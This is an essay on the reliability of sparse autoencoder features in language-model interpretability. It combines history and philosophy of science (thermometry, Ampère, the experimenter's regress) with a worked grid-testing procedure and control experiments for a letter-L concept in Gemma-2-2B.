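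A pragmatist can avoid most of this dispute by choosing settings for a particular job. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and using whichever works best. They don't claim to know whether canonical units exist, and their methods can't identify the right width for a task in advance. Smith's essay helps show where this approach is enough. An incomplete list of latents is enough for someone looking for an example of worrying behaviour, but not for someone trying to show that a model is safe by checking all its features.

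The pragmatic view does not explain why useful descriptions work. Dennett makes this point against the philosopher Richard Rorty, who, as Dennett reads him, denies that any form of realism could explain why attributing beliefs to people works so well. A sailor off the coast of Maine does better with a nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas because the chart represents the coast. If one SAE consistently removes a concept from a model better than another does, there is presumably also a reason, and part of it may be how the model represents that concept.

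### Whether two SAEs count as two instruments

Scientists often rule out an artifact by detecting the same thing in several ways. Ian Hacking's *Representing and Intervening* (1983) discusses small dense bodies in blood platelets that appear under both an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope. The two instruments rely on different physical processes, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence if both produced the same false dots in the same places.

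William Wimsatt's essay *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981) generalises the argument. A result is robust if independent methods lead to it, and the methods are independent if they would go wrong for different reasons. He warns that agreement can mislead when the methods share an unnoticed assumption.

Two SAEs with different seeds share the loss, the encoder design, the language model and usually the training text, so their agreement can be weaker evidence than agreement between SAEs that err independently. Suppose an SAE is three times as likely to have a latent for some concept when the model uses that concept as when it doesn't. If five SAEs err independently and all have the latent, the odds that the model uses the concept rise by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. If the shared loss and data entirely determine whether the latent appears, all five will always agree, and the odds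 rise only by a factor of 3, however many SAEs are trained.

Real SAEs fall somewhere between these extremes, depending on the error in question. Training with a second seed is a good check against accidents of the starting weights, but not against absorption, which lowers the loss whatever the seed. Changing from an L1 penalty to TopK tests for effects specific to L1, such as shrunken activations, but Chanin and colleagues found absorption with both. A Matryoshka SAE is a more independent check on absorption because its training objective discourages absorption, though that objective still rewards sparse reconstruction.

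Methods that don't use the SAE loss provide better evidence that a concept isn't an SAE artifact. Bhalla and colleagues' weekday experiment used no SAE, so it does more to rule out an artifact than training SAEs with ten more seeds would. The same is true of using a probe and ablation together in the case of "short".

But ablation has its own errors. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which temporarily silencing a brain region stopped the birds' song at once, while permanently damaging the same region disrupted it only for a time. The sudden silencing had disturbed other parts of the song circuit, so it exaggerated the region's own contribution. In language models, ablation can instead understate a component's contribution. After researchers remove an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, later parts of the model sometimes partly compensate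 for the loss.

### The experimenter's regress

Independent methods help only if researchers can tell which ones work. Harry Collins argues in *Changing Order* (1985) that at the edge of knowledge they often can't. His main example is the search for gravitational waves, which the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting with large metal bars around 1970. Other groups with similar bars found nothing. Physicists had to know the right result to judge whether a detector was good. But the right result depended on whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth, and they needed a good detector to find that out. Collins calls this circle the experimenter's regress, and he argues that physicists settled the dispute through social negotiation because no test could settle it.

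Allan Franklin replied in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994) that the physicists had other evidence. Weber's critics sent pulses of known energy into their detectors and checked whether the detectors registered them. They also compared ways of analysing the data and found that Weber's method detected these test pulses less well than their own. Weber had also reported simultaneous signals in his detector and another group's when the two records were actually about four hours apart. None of these checks required knowing whether gravitational waves had arrived. Collins answers that a test pulse is informative only if it resembles the real signal, and that whether it did was part of the physicists' disagreement.

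For SAEs, the circle would be to define a good SAE as one that finds the model's true features, and the true features as whatever a good SAE finds. Synthetic data serve the same purpose as Franklin's test pulses. Researchers put in known features and see which SAEs recover them, which is how they discovered that a low L0 mixes features and that nesting causes absorption. But Collins's answer also applies here, since researchers chose to make the synthetic features directions, and success on these data doesn't show that an SAE would work on whatever else a language model contains.

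Probes offer another way out of Collins's circle, because their labels don't come from an SAE. But people choose the concepts, so a critic could say that probes only replace one human choice with another. This objection is weak for first letters, because researchers chose to ask about spelling but didn't choose that "short" starts with S, or that the model's answer would depend on the probe's direction. The objection is stronger for a concept such as deception, because people may disagree about which examples are deceptive. If they judge the labels by whether a good probe can learn them, they are back in the circle.

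A probe can also succeed by reading information that the model doesn't use. Hu and colleagues distinguish between the information that someone can read from a system and the information that the system uses. In human vision, for example, researchers can read the category of an object from activity in many brain areas, but only some of that activity predicts how people will categorise it. Language models can likewise encode grammatical properties that their task doesn't require. An SAE with no latent for such a property would miss something present in the activations, but that property might not affect the model's behaviour.

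Dvořák faced the regress when his two absorption metrics gave conflicting results for capitalisation. He didn't know how much absorption there was, so he couldn't pick the metric that gave the right answer. He followed Franklin's approach and tested the projection metric on random directions, where there should have been no absorption, and the ablation metric on a harder spelling task, where there should have been some. These checks make it harder to dismiss the ablation metric's result as a failure to detect anything, but they can't rule out that the metric misses absorption in capitalisation that it would detect in spelling.

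Such checks work only for concepts that someone has already named and can label. But one of the main reasons to train an SAE is to find concepts that nobody has thought of, and a researcher can't prepare a probe for those in advance. The researcher first has to name the candidate concept from the SAE's latents, then collect new examples that could show the name is wrong.

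## What exploratory experimentation recommends when the instrument changes the result

Researchers in a new field often name concepts before anyone can test them. Historians and philosophers of science call this kind of work exploratory experimentation. With no settled theory to test, the experimenter varies the conditions systematically and looks for regularities and for concepts that can express them. In the nineteenth century, André-Marie Ampère and Henri Victor Regnault each faced a case where the instrument affected the result, and how they dealt with it suggests what to do about an SAE whose latents change with its settings.

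### Experiments with no theory to test

Several writers introduced the term "exploratory experimentation" independently in the 1990s. Friedrich Steinle (1997), in *Entering New Fields*, used it for periods when scientists have no theory of the phenomena and perhaps no suitable concepts either. Arthur Eddington's eclipse observations, by contrast, tested existing theories. He wanted to know whether stars near the sun appeared shifted by the amount Einstein's theory predicted or by the amount Newton's did.

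Elliott (2007), in *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology*, finds four main features in Steinle's account:

- The experimenter varies many conditions systematically.
- The aim is to find regularities, often of the form "if this, then that".
- Stating the regularities may require new concepts or changes to old ones.
- The experimenter tries to strip the set-up down to the conditions that the effect needs, so that the regularity is easy to see.

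Goethe's work on colour has all four. *Exploratory Experimentation* (Ribe and Steinle, 2002) describes how he looked at painted images through a prism and varied their shape, size, colour and orientation, as well as the prism's angle and its distance from the image. Complicated images produced a confusion of coloured fringes, but a single straight boundary between black and white, parallel to the prism's axis, produced a much simpler pattern. With the prism's refracting angle held downward, he saw red and yellow if the black was above the white, and blue and violet if the black was below.

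Goethe then moved from the simple cases back to the complicated ones. A white strip on a black background has one boundary of each kind. If the strip is narrow enough, the yellow fringe from one boundary meets the blue fringe from the other and makes green, which completes Newton's spectrum. Goethe therefore considered the spectrum a compound of two simpler effects.

Newton had also looked through a prism at a card painted in two colours and seen fringes at the border, but he immediately connected them to his existing theory that light consisted of particles moving at different speeds. When a critic later sent him many variations on his experiments, Newton told him to try only the decisive one, asking, "where one will do, what need of many?" Ribe and Steinle consider Newton's approach reasonable for his purpose of treating light mathematically. They place the two styles at different points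 on a spectrum, and which works better depends partly on how far the field has developed.

Waters (2007), in *The Nature and Context of Exploratory Experimentation*, says that theory typically informs exploratory experiments without driving them. Elliott's main example is research on whether nanoparticles, which are less than about 100 nanometres across, are poisonous. Toxicologists expected harm to depend on the mass of a dose, but a smaller mass of nanoparticles can do more harm if it has a larger surface area. Cutting a cube into 1,000 equal cubes, for example, multiplies its total surface area by ten without changing its mass. The expectation about mass gave researchers a starting point and helped them see that something was wrong, but it didn't show which other properties mattered. A plan for testing nanoparticles listed more than a dozen, including shape, surface charge and crystal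 structure.

Another approach is to vary the technique instead of the conditions. Richard Burian's example is the biologist Jean Brachet, who wanted to find out where and when nucleic acids occur in cells. Beauchemin and Staley explain in *The epistemological significance of exploratory experimentation* that Brachet used several techniques and checked them against each other. This let him locate the nucleic acids without first settling what they did there.

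Much SAE research fits these descriptions. The linear representation hypothesis informs the decoder's design, but no theory predicts which latents a 16,000-latent SAE should have, or which should replace them in a 65,000-latent SAE.

### Ampère's needle

In 1820, Hans Christian Oersted announced that an electric current moves a magnetic needle. People had looked for an effect like this without success for the twenty years since the invention of the battery, as Steinle notes in *„Electrischer Conflict“ mit Potential*. Ampère began his own experiments at once.

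An ordinary compass needle was a poor instrument for them because the earth was already pulling on it. In modern terms, if a wire runs north to south above the needle, the needle settles at an angle θ from north, where

$$\tan\theta = \frac{B_{\text{wire}}}{B_{\text{earth}}}$$

and the two terms on the right are the strength of the wire's magnetic field at the needle and of the horizontal part of the earth's. If the wire's field is half as strong as the earth's, the needle turns by 27 degrees. It turns by 45 degrees if they are equal and by 63 if the wire's is twice as strong. If the wire runs east to west instead, the same current may not move the needle at all. All these angles are correct, but each of them describes the wire and the earth together.

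Ampère built what he called an astatic needle, which could turn only in the plane perpendicular to the earth's magnetic force, so that force could not turn it. When a wire stretched alongside carried a current, weak or strong, the needle now settled at a right angle to the wire.

Ampère still had to say which way the needle pointed. "East" and "west" didn't work, because the needle's direction changed with the direction of the current and with whether the wire passed above or below it. He imagined a person lying along the wire and facing the needle, with the current entering at the feet and leaving at the head. The needle's north pole always points to that person's left. The new concept "left of the current" let him cover every position of the wire with one short rule.

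Steinle (2002), in *Challenging Established Concepts*, treats this work by Ampère as exploratory experimentation. Ampère found a condition that was producing much of the variation in the angle and removed its influence, instead of averaging the many angles he could have measured or looking for the most convincing one. He could remove it because he already knew the direction of the earth's force from measurements that didn't involve electric currents.

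His later work relied much more on theory. He set out to explain all these effects by a force between very short pieces of current (Hofmann 2026, *The providential timing of scientific discovery*). He based his formula for this force on four experiments in which the forces cancelled and a movable part of the apparatus stayed still.

### Regnault's thermometers

Unlike Ampère, early researchers on temperature had no outside source of information about what was disturbing their instruments. They could mark any thermometer at the freezing and boiling points of water, but thermometers that agreed at those two points disagreed in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50 degrees, one filled with alcohol read 44 and one filled with water read 26. To find out which liquid expanded evenly, they needed to know the real temperatures, and for that they needed a thermometer they could trust.

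Hasok Chang tells the story in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), and NYU's lecture notes on the book reproduce many of the measurements. In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc tried to avoid the circularity by mixing hot and cold water in known amounts and calculating the temperature of the mixture. When the calculated temperature was 40, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so he preferred mercury. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. John Dalton rejected that assumption, and nobody could check it without a reliable thermometer.

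In the 1840s, Regnault asked an easier question. If mercury thermometers are trustworthy, then two of them should at least agree with each other. He compared mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass, with these results for two of them:

| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass | Gap between the mercury thermometers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
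| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 | 1.55 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 | 4.64 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | 6.50 |

Glass also expands when heated, and different kinds expand by different amounts. The thermometers agreed at 100 degrees because that was one of the points used to calibrate them, so their agreement was no evidence that they could be trusted at other temperatures.

Regnault also compared two air thermometers, one filled with denser air than the other. At about 340 degrees they differed by only 0.29 degrees. He decided to use air thermometers for all his measurements above 100 degrees.

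The test relies on what Chang calls the principle of single value, which says that a real physical property can't have two values in the same situation. It doesn't rely on any theory of heat. But Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, points out that the test didn't prove the air thermometer right. Someone could always have varied another part of the design, and at some point Regnault had to judge that he had checked enough. The test could also have been inconclusive. Thermometers of the same type might have agreed with each other but contradicted those of another type, or every type might have failed the test.

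An instrument that fails over one range can still be useful over another. Regnault still used mercury thermometers to measure the temperature of the air in the thin connecting tubes of his air thermometer. Any error would have been small, because the tubes held little air and mercury thermometers agreed well enough near ordinary temperatures.

### Applying this to SAE settings

The simplest lesson is to treat a setting as a variable and report how the result changes with it. Dvořák's absorption rates for Gemma Scope fell by a factor of more than twelve as L0 rose, so no single rate describes these SAEs, and a curve of absorption rate against L0 is more useful.

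A curve also needs enough points to show where it changes direction. In some of the experiments by Peng and colleagues, a general feature became harder to find as the SAE grew, and then easier again. A researcher who compared only two widths might report a decline, an improvement or no change, depending on which two they picked. Goethe recommended a series of experiments in which each differs only slightly from the one before. With SAEs, that means training at intermediate widths even when the smallest and largest already look different.

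Changing only one thing is harder, because a wider SAE often also has a different L0 and more training data. These side effects are like the earth's pull on Ampère's needle. TopK can keep L0 constant, and researchers with enough computing power can keep the amount of data constant. But an SAE must have some L0, so researchers can't cancel its influence completely, the way Ampère could cancel the earth's. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that the right L0 depends on the width, so comparing two widths at the same L0 is a different experiment from comparing them at the L0 that suits each. If the two comparisons give different answers, the effect of width depends on how L0 is set, which is worth reporting.

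Another recommendation is to look for conditions that make an effect disappear. Conditions that make no difference are also informative. In the 1950s, Edwin Land projected two black-and-white transparencies onto one screen, using red light for one and white light for the other. The accepted theory predicted only shades of pink, but viewers saw many colours. Land ran 22 variations of the experiment. The colours appeared at once, which ruled out a slow adjustment of the eye, and they hardly changed with the brightness of the beams, which ruled out explanations that depended on brightness.

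The toy experiments of Chanin and colleagues narrow down the causes of absorption in the same way:

| Condition in the toy model | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| As many latents as features | Absorption | It doesn't need a shortage of latents |
| BatchTopK instead of an L1 penalty | Absorption | It doesn't need an L1 penalty |
| The child sometimes appears without the parent | Partial absorption | It doesn't need perfect nesting |
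| The features occur independently | No absorption | It needs some dependence between features, at least in this set-up |

Nobody can run the last of these tests on a language model's spelling, because "short" can't occur without its S, but researchers can change the SAE instead. Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka SAE had far less absorption than an ordinary one, which is evidence that the ordinary training objective had been keeping general latents from activating. It is weaker evidence about the model, because the Matryoshka SAE's own training objective favors general latents.

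Sometimes a regularity stays hidden because researchers describe the conditions in the wrong terms. In 1831, Michael Faraday found that moving a magnet near a wire can produce a current, but for months he couldn't say when. He described the motion in terms of the magnet's poles, the directions of the wire and the magnet, and compass directions, but each description failed for some of his results. Then he tried the curves that iron filings form around a magnet, which most people had regarded as a curiosity. A current appeared when the wire cut across these curves, and that rule covered all his experiments.

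Some regularities about SAEs may need to be stated in terms other than width. Templeton and colleagues' rule for how common a concept must be to get its own latent uses the number of working latents. For their largest SAE, using the stated width instead would have made the predicted threshold almost three times too low. Researchers studying nanoparticles made a similar change from mass to surface area. The individual latent may also be the wrong unit in some cases. If latents rotate within a plane from one seed to the next, researchers would find a regularity by tracking planes but not by tracking individual latents.

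Regnault's test suggests checking whether SAEs of one type agree before trusting any of them. A type could mean one architecture with a fixed width, L0 and training text, and the researcher would vary the seed and data order. Similar reconstruction error doesn't count as agreement, because training pushes every SAE to reduce that error, just as calibration made Regnault's thermometers agree at 100 degrees. Paulo and Belrose's finding that two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents is closer to his comparison at 350 degrees, where calibration didn't guarantee agreement.

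The principle of single value doesn't fit lists of latents as well as it fits temperatures, though, because a room has one temperature but a model may have several correct lists, for the reasons Dennett gives about patterns. A mismatch between two lists is therefore not enough to discredit both. The test works better on questions that should have one answer, such as whether the model uses the S direction to spell "short", or which plane its weekdays lie in. If SAEs of the same type lead to different answers to such a question, researchers shouldn't rely on that type to answer it.

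Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. Two broken thermometers agree perfectly if both are stuck at 20 degrees. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, the L1 SAEs were the most stable but reconstructed the activations less well than a TopK SAE with a similar L0. Someone who chose an SAE type by agreement alone would have lost some reconstruction accuracy without noticing.

### Splitting, absorption and hedging as findings

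Researchers formed the main concepts of this field largely by varying the instrument. Bricken and colleagues saw splitting, which isn't visible in a single SAE, by comparing SAEs of different widths. *Feature Hedging* looked for hedging in Gemma by adding latents to trained SAEs.

To detect absorption, Chanin and colleagues also needed an independent standard. They used spelling, which showed them the gaps in a latent, and then varied the SAE's settings to find out when the gaps appeared. This is closer to Brachet's cross-checking than to varying a single setting.

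Each concept belongs to an if–then regularity. If an SAE becomes wider, for example, several narrower latents tend to replace some of its broad ones. Such regularities can be more reliable than any one list of latents. When Paulo and Belrose changed only the seed, more than half of their latents did not reappear. But two other groups, using other models, confirmed their finding that raising k makes TopK SAEs less consistent. Toy models, a proof, the original experiments on Gemma and Dvořák's later measurements all support the link between sparsity and absorption. A researcher who trains a new SAE can't assume it will contain latent 6510, but can expect gaps in its general latents if it is very sparse.

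Not every regularity is this secure. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than L1, while two other groups found the reverse. The rule that wider SAEs absorb more may hold only over some range of widths, since Peng and colleagues recovered some general features best at very large widths. Some individual latents, meanwhile, are very secure, such as those that recurred in nearly all of Gerasimov and colleagues' 96 runs. Regularities still have an advantage because they describe how results change with the settings, so researchers can test them by changing the settings.

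The meanings of "splitting" and "absorption" are still changing. Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" for specific latents collapsing into a general one, which is almost the reverse of its original meaning. Dorrell describes ordinary absorption as a form of splitting. Steinle's article on Ampère opens with the biologist Ludwik Fleck's remark that experiments are less well defined the newer a field is, and the same is true of its vocabulary. If Dorrell's account holds for real SAEs, the two terms might turn out to describe the same regularity, much as Goethe saw his fringes and Newton's spectrum as a single regularity.

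### Too much freedom, hidden theory and facts about the instrument

A researcher who is free to vary everything can also pick whatever looks best. Suppose a pattern has a 5% chance of appearing by accident at any one setting. If someone tries 20 settings and the accidents are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. SAEs trained on the same activations aren't independent, so the true figure would differ, but the risk remains. Song and colleagues, for example, chose each architecture's settings to maximise the consistency they were measuring. They disclosed this, so readers know not to take the score for a typical result.

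Feest and Devezer (2025), in *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research (And Why it Matters)*, argue that selection of this kind is bad exploration. They want exploration to be a thorough, planned search of the possibilities, with its assumptions stated openly, and point out that nobody would send explorers to the Arctic without a plan. They criticise the view, common in debates about failed replications in psychology, that researchers may search their data however they like, and even report results selectively, as long as they label the search exploratory. For SAEs, their approach would mean choosing the range of widths and L0 values before looking at the latents, and reporting the settings where the pattern didn't appear.

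This is good advice, but no one can follow it completely. An SAE has at least seven settings: the sparsity rule, width, L0, layer, training text, amount of text and seed. Trying five values of each would take 78,125 separate training runs. Researchers have to leave out most of these combinations, and choosing which ones is another opportunity for selection. Elliott suggests that a community can cover more conditions than any one laboratory, because different groups will try different things. This helps less when many groups download the same public SAEs. All the Gemma Scope SAEs started from one seed, so a hundred studies of them would explore very little of the variation between seeds.

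What counts as enough also depends on the purpose. Beauchemin and Staley argue that no experiment is exploratory in itself. They compare two kinds of search for new particles at the Large Hadron Collider, one aimed at a specific hypothesis and the other open to many kinds of deviation, and conclude that the searches differ in their aims and in how those aims affect physicists' choices. By the same reasoning, a sweep over L0 is exploratory for someone looking for patterns, and a test for someone checking a trend that another team has reported. The greater danger is missing a pattern in the first case and believing a false one in the second.

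A different objection is that the settings already contain a theory. Every SAE that Leask and colleagues compared rebuilds an activation vector by adding up directions. If that is the wrong way to divide the model's activity, trying eight widths won't reveal it. An assumption can easily control how a researcher interprets an observation. Newton, for example, saw coloured fringes much like Goethe's and recorded them as evidence about particles of light.

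Waters's distinction answers part of this. An experiment can use theoretical assumptions without being designed to confirm them, and its results can still go against what the researchers hoped for. When Bricken and colleagues compared autoencoders of different widths, for example, the results counted against the simplest version of their conjecture about an idealised set of features. Researchers can also vary some of the assumptions, as they did with SpaDE and SASA.

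But these designs still reconstruct the activation as a sum. Exploration with SAEs can't expose an assumption that every available SAE shares. Exposing it requires another kind of evidence, such as Bhalla and colleagues' experiment with weekdays.

The hardest objection to answer seems to be that regularities in SAEs may reveal little about language models. Absorption also appears in SAEs trained on synthetic data, with no language model involved, so finding it again in Gemma might only confirm a property of SAEs.

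Researchers who understand an instrument can still use that knowledge to decide which conclusions to withdraw, such as that a model lacks a general feature because the SAE's general latent does not activate. They can also keep the SAE's settings fixed and change the model. Gerasimov and colleagues did this with trained and untrained versions of GPT-2 and found far fewer stable latents in the untrained one.

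The experiment shows that training the model matters, but not what the stable latents represent. To turn a regularity about SAEs into a statement about a model, a researcher must already know something about the model, as Ampère knew the direction of the earth's force. Probes and ablation provide that knowledge for spelling, but nothing yet provides it for most of the concepts that people hope to discover with SAEs. Thermometry was in a similar position after Regnault, whose air thermometers agreed with each other although no one had shown that they were right. Granados Mateo explains that theory later justified them by connecting the behaviour of gases to an absolute scale of temperature, but SAE research has no equivalent theory.

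Even very good exploration can leave open what explains the regularities it finds. Jutta Schickore, whose criticism Beauchemin and Staley try to answer, complains that writers on exploratory experiments have described what scientists did without explaining how it justified their conclusions. Ampère and Faraday both explored the effect that Oersted had announced, and both found regularities that held. According to the University of Pittsburgh Press, which publishes Steinle's book about them, they developed incompatible theories from their work, with Ampère's followers explaining the effects by forces acting at a distance and Faraday's by fields. Two researchers could likewise agree on exactly how the latents vary with width and L0 and still disagree about whether the model contains anything that deserves to be called a feature.

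## Testing one concept across settings

A single claim about a model is easier to test than a list of latents. One example is the claim that Gemma-2-2B represents that a word starts with L. Before training any SAEs, the researcher has to decide what the claim means and how to check it without an SAE.

The claim is that the activations contain the information and that the model uses it when it spells. To test the first part, the researcher trains a linear probe on some words and tests it on others, so that it can't succeed by memorising words. To test the second, they remove the probe's direction from the activations and measure how far the model's score for L falls relative to the other letters, then repeat this with random directions. If the probe fails, or if removing random directions has as large an effect, the claim has no support yet, and finding a latent with a convincing label wouldn't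 provide any.

The researcher should also say in advance whether a single latent must capture the concept. In building synthetic tests, Chanin assumes that a human concept need not match one feature, and gives the example of "is letter L", which a model might represent as capital L or lower-case l. If the claim covers both, two latents that divide the words by case are acceptable.

A supervised dictionary extends the idea of a probe from one concept to many. It has one direction per labelled property, computed from the labels instead of from a sparsity loss. In the simplest version, the direction for L is the average activation on L-words minus the average on all words. For a single letter, a probe serves the same purpose. Supervised dictionaries go back at least to *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024).

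### Training the grid

Suppose the researcher chooses widths of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536, L0 values of 50, 200 and 400, and five seeds, which makes 3 × 3 × 5 = 45 SAEs. The L0 values fall below, near and above the level that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated for layer 12 of this model at the middle width. BatchTopK holds L0 at the chosen value, and every SAE trains on the same amount of text. The order of the text changes with the seed, because a shared order would probably inflate the agreement between runs.

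The procedure for each SAE is then:

1. Pick the best latents for L on one half of the words and score them on the other half. Among 65,536 latents, some will fit any one set of words by luck.
2. Measure precision and recall, for each latent and for the group.
3. Ablate the group, keep the SAE's reconstruction error in place, and compare the effect with that of removing the probe's direction.
4. Run the absorption test on the words that the group misses.
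5. Match the latents to those from the other seeds by decoder direction, then check that matched latents fire on the same words.
6. Report the result, including for SAEs with no usable L latent.

Five seeds give only a rough estimate of how often a latent recurs. A latent that appears in all five runs of a cell (one width at one L0) could still have a true recurrence rate as low as 55%, since a latent with that rate would appear in all five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). A single seed would be much less reliable. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each, and on several standard metrics a different version scored best with each seed.

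Scoring also adds noise. When he scored one Gemma Scope SAE with five different evaluation seeds on a five-dataset benchmark, the accuracy of single-latent probes had a standard deviation of 0.009. He puts the smallest reliable difference between two single-run scores at about 3.9 standard deviations, or 0.035 here. With 113 datasets it fell to 0.004. The researcher can run the same check on the L-words before calling one cell better than another.

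### One cell with numbers

The numbers in this example are illustrative. In one SAE of width 32,768 at an L0 of 200, the researcher tests 1,000 L-words that the probe classifies correctly:

| What happens | L-words |
|---|---|
| The first latent fires | 560 |
| Only the second latent fires | 370 |
| Both are silent, and the word passes the absorption test | 40 |
| Both are silent, with no explanation | 30 |

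The first latent has a recall of 56%, and the pair has 93%. Suppose the test also includes 25,000 words that start with other letters, and that the first latent fires on 30 of them and the pair on 50. The pair then has 930 correct firings out of 980, a precision of 95%. With only 1,000 other words and the same rate of false firings, its precision would be 99.8%. Because precision depends on the mix of words, the mix has to stay the same in every cell.

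Adding the second latent raises F1 from 0.70 to 0.94. Chanin and colleagues count a gain above 0.03 as a split, so this qualifies. If the first latent fires on lower-case words and the second on capitalized ones, the two are easy to label. If the division follows no visible rule, the researcher should check whether SAEs trained with other seeds divide the words the same way.

The 40 absorbed words give a rate of 4%, plus or minus a sampling error of about 1.2 percentage points. More specific latents, perhaps one for "lion", carry the L direction on these words.

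The other 30 words shouldn't be counted as absorption. Several latents may share the L direction on those words, so that none stands out. Ablating them together would test this. The SAE may also have lost the direction. If an activation's projection on the probe is 10 and its reconstruction's is only 3, the other 7 is in the reconstruction error. Or the model may spell those words some other way, in which case removing the probe's direction should barely change its answer.

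### Verdicts from the whole grid

One cell can't show whether the 40 absorbed words reflect the sparsity level or an accident of training. If the count rose to 150 at an L0 of 50 and fell to 5 at an L0 of 400, in all five seeds, sparsity would be the likely cause. The main patterns support different verdicts:

| Verdict | Pattern over the grid | Practical consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Matching latents in nearly every run, with recall close to the probe's | The latent can serve as an L detector within the tested range |
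| Split | One latent in narrow SAEs and several in wide ones, covering the same words and dividing them alike across seeds | Report the group as well as its members |
| Absorbed | Gaps that recur across seeds, usually growing with width or sparsity, where specific latents carry the L direction | Silence doesn't show that the model lacks the information |
| Mixed | A direction that also carries other concepts, so that ablation disturbs unrelated answers, especially in narrow or very sparse SAEs | Avoid using it to edit the model |
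| Specific to one run | A latent in one or two seeds, with no counterpart that covers the same words | Don't treat it as a unit of the model |

A concept can get more than one verdict. For example, the worked cell suggests a split with a little absorption. None of the verdicts decides the original claim, because training the probe and removing its direction already tested that. The grid shows how far someone could have relied on an SAE to find the same thing.

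### Why a high discovery score need not mean a causal role

The procedure ablates latents even when they detect L almost perfectly, because a latent that detects L well may have little effect on the model's output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example from Gemma-2-9B. The model completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that a discovery method ranked first for the task barely changed this probability, while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The edit to the activations was four times larger for the top-ranked latent. Guo, Li and Chen picked this example after seeing the overall results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

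Part of the reason is that ordinary text doesn't move activations in every direction. Suppose the observed activations are (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0). One model outputs the first number, and another outputs the first number minus five times the second. Both output 1, 2 and 3, so no score computed from the observed activations and outputs could distinguish the two models. A latent with the direction (0.6, 0.8) correlates perfectly with the output in both, but adding one unit of that direction raises the first model's output by 0.6 and lowers the second's by 3.4.

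Guo and colleagues prove this for any edit that goes outside the span of the observed differences between activations. In their data, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside that span, but this is partly because each group had at most eleven prompts, whose activations can differ along at most ten dimensions.

A researcher with access to the model's weights can do better by using gradients. The first-order effect of an edit Δ is

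$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^{\top}\,\nabla F(H)\right]$$

where H is the activation, F is the output and ∇F gives the output's sensitivity to each entry of H. In tests on four pairs of models and SAEs, gradients predicted the direction of an ablation's effect in 91% to 97% of cases, and linear probes in 17% to 35%. The probe figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, probably in part because a probe that reads only the last token predicts no change at all for a latent that fires earlier.

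An edit that changes the model's answer can still mislead, because it may act through a route that the model doesn't normally use, as Lamsiyah and colleagues describe. Suppose a concept puts the activation at (1, 0) when present and (−1, 0) when absent, and later layers use only the second number. The concept then has no effect on the output. But if a researcher copies the activation's component along the direction (1, 1)/√2 from a case with the concept to one without, the activation becomes (0, 1) and the output changes from 0 to 1. For the letter L, the researcher can guard against this by checking that activations in ordinary text also differ between L-words and other words along the part of the direction that affects the answer.

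### Controls with random parts

One control is to repeat the analysis on an untrained model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Some copies kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, while others had random ones. The researchers then scored automatically generated descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE.

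Trained and random models often had similar scores, although the gap was wider for small models. A further control gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, and the scores fell almost to chance. A random network can apparently preserve enough of the text's structure to produce latents that are easy to describe.

Heap and colleagues still found a difference between the latents of trained and random models when they measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, while in random models latents tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens. So a latent for the word "lion" is weak evidence of learning compared with one that fires on hundreds of different L-words.

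The result of the L test on a random model may depend on whether the embeddings are random or trained. With random embeddings, "lion" and "lamp" have no more in common than "lion" and "table", so a probe shouldn't generalise to held-out words. With trained embeddings it might, because they may already contain spelling. Success there would suggest that the later layers passed the information on without having to compute it. The causal half of the test can't be run on these models, because they can't answer the spelling question.

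Another control keeps the language model and randomises part of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this in three ways and report that the results match those of trained SAEs. Their figures for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, at layer 12 and an L0 of 160, include these:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Causal editing |
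|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Decoder fixed at random directions | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Decoder kept close to random directions | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The editing score measures whether swapping latent values changes one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others. Across two models and several layers and architectures, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. No single baseline comes close on every measure, so "match" seems too strong for these results.

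The baseline that scored best on editing is also less random than it sounds, because its decoder directions could move during training as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. For example, adding 0.8 times the starting direction to 0.6 times a perpendicular feature direction, both of unit length, gives a direction that meets this limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. The latent for words starting with S had roughly the same similarity with its probe, so the limit still allowed these SAEs to learn.

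The fixed decoder is a stricter test. SAEs with one scored 0.692, against 0.721 for normal SAEs, which is a good reason to distrust a single-latent score on its own. In the L test, the researcher could train a few SAEs with fixed random decoders in one cell. If their best latents detected L-words about as well as those of normal SAEs, high precision and recall wouldn't show that training had found the L direction.

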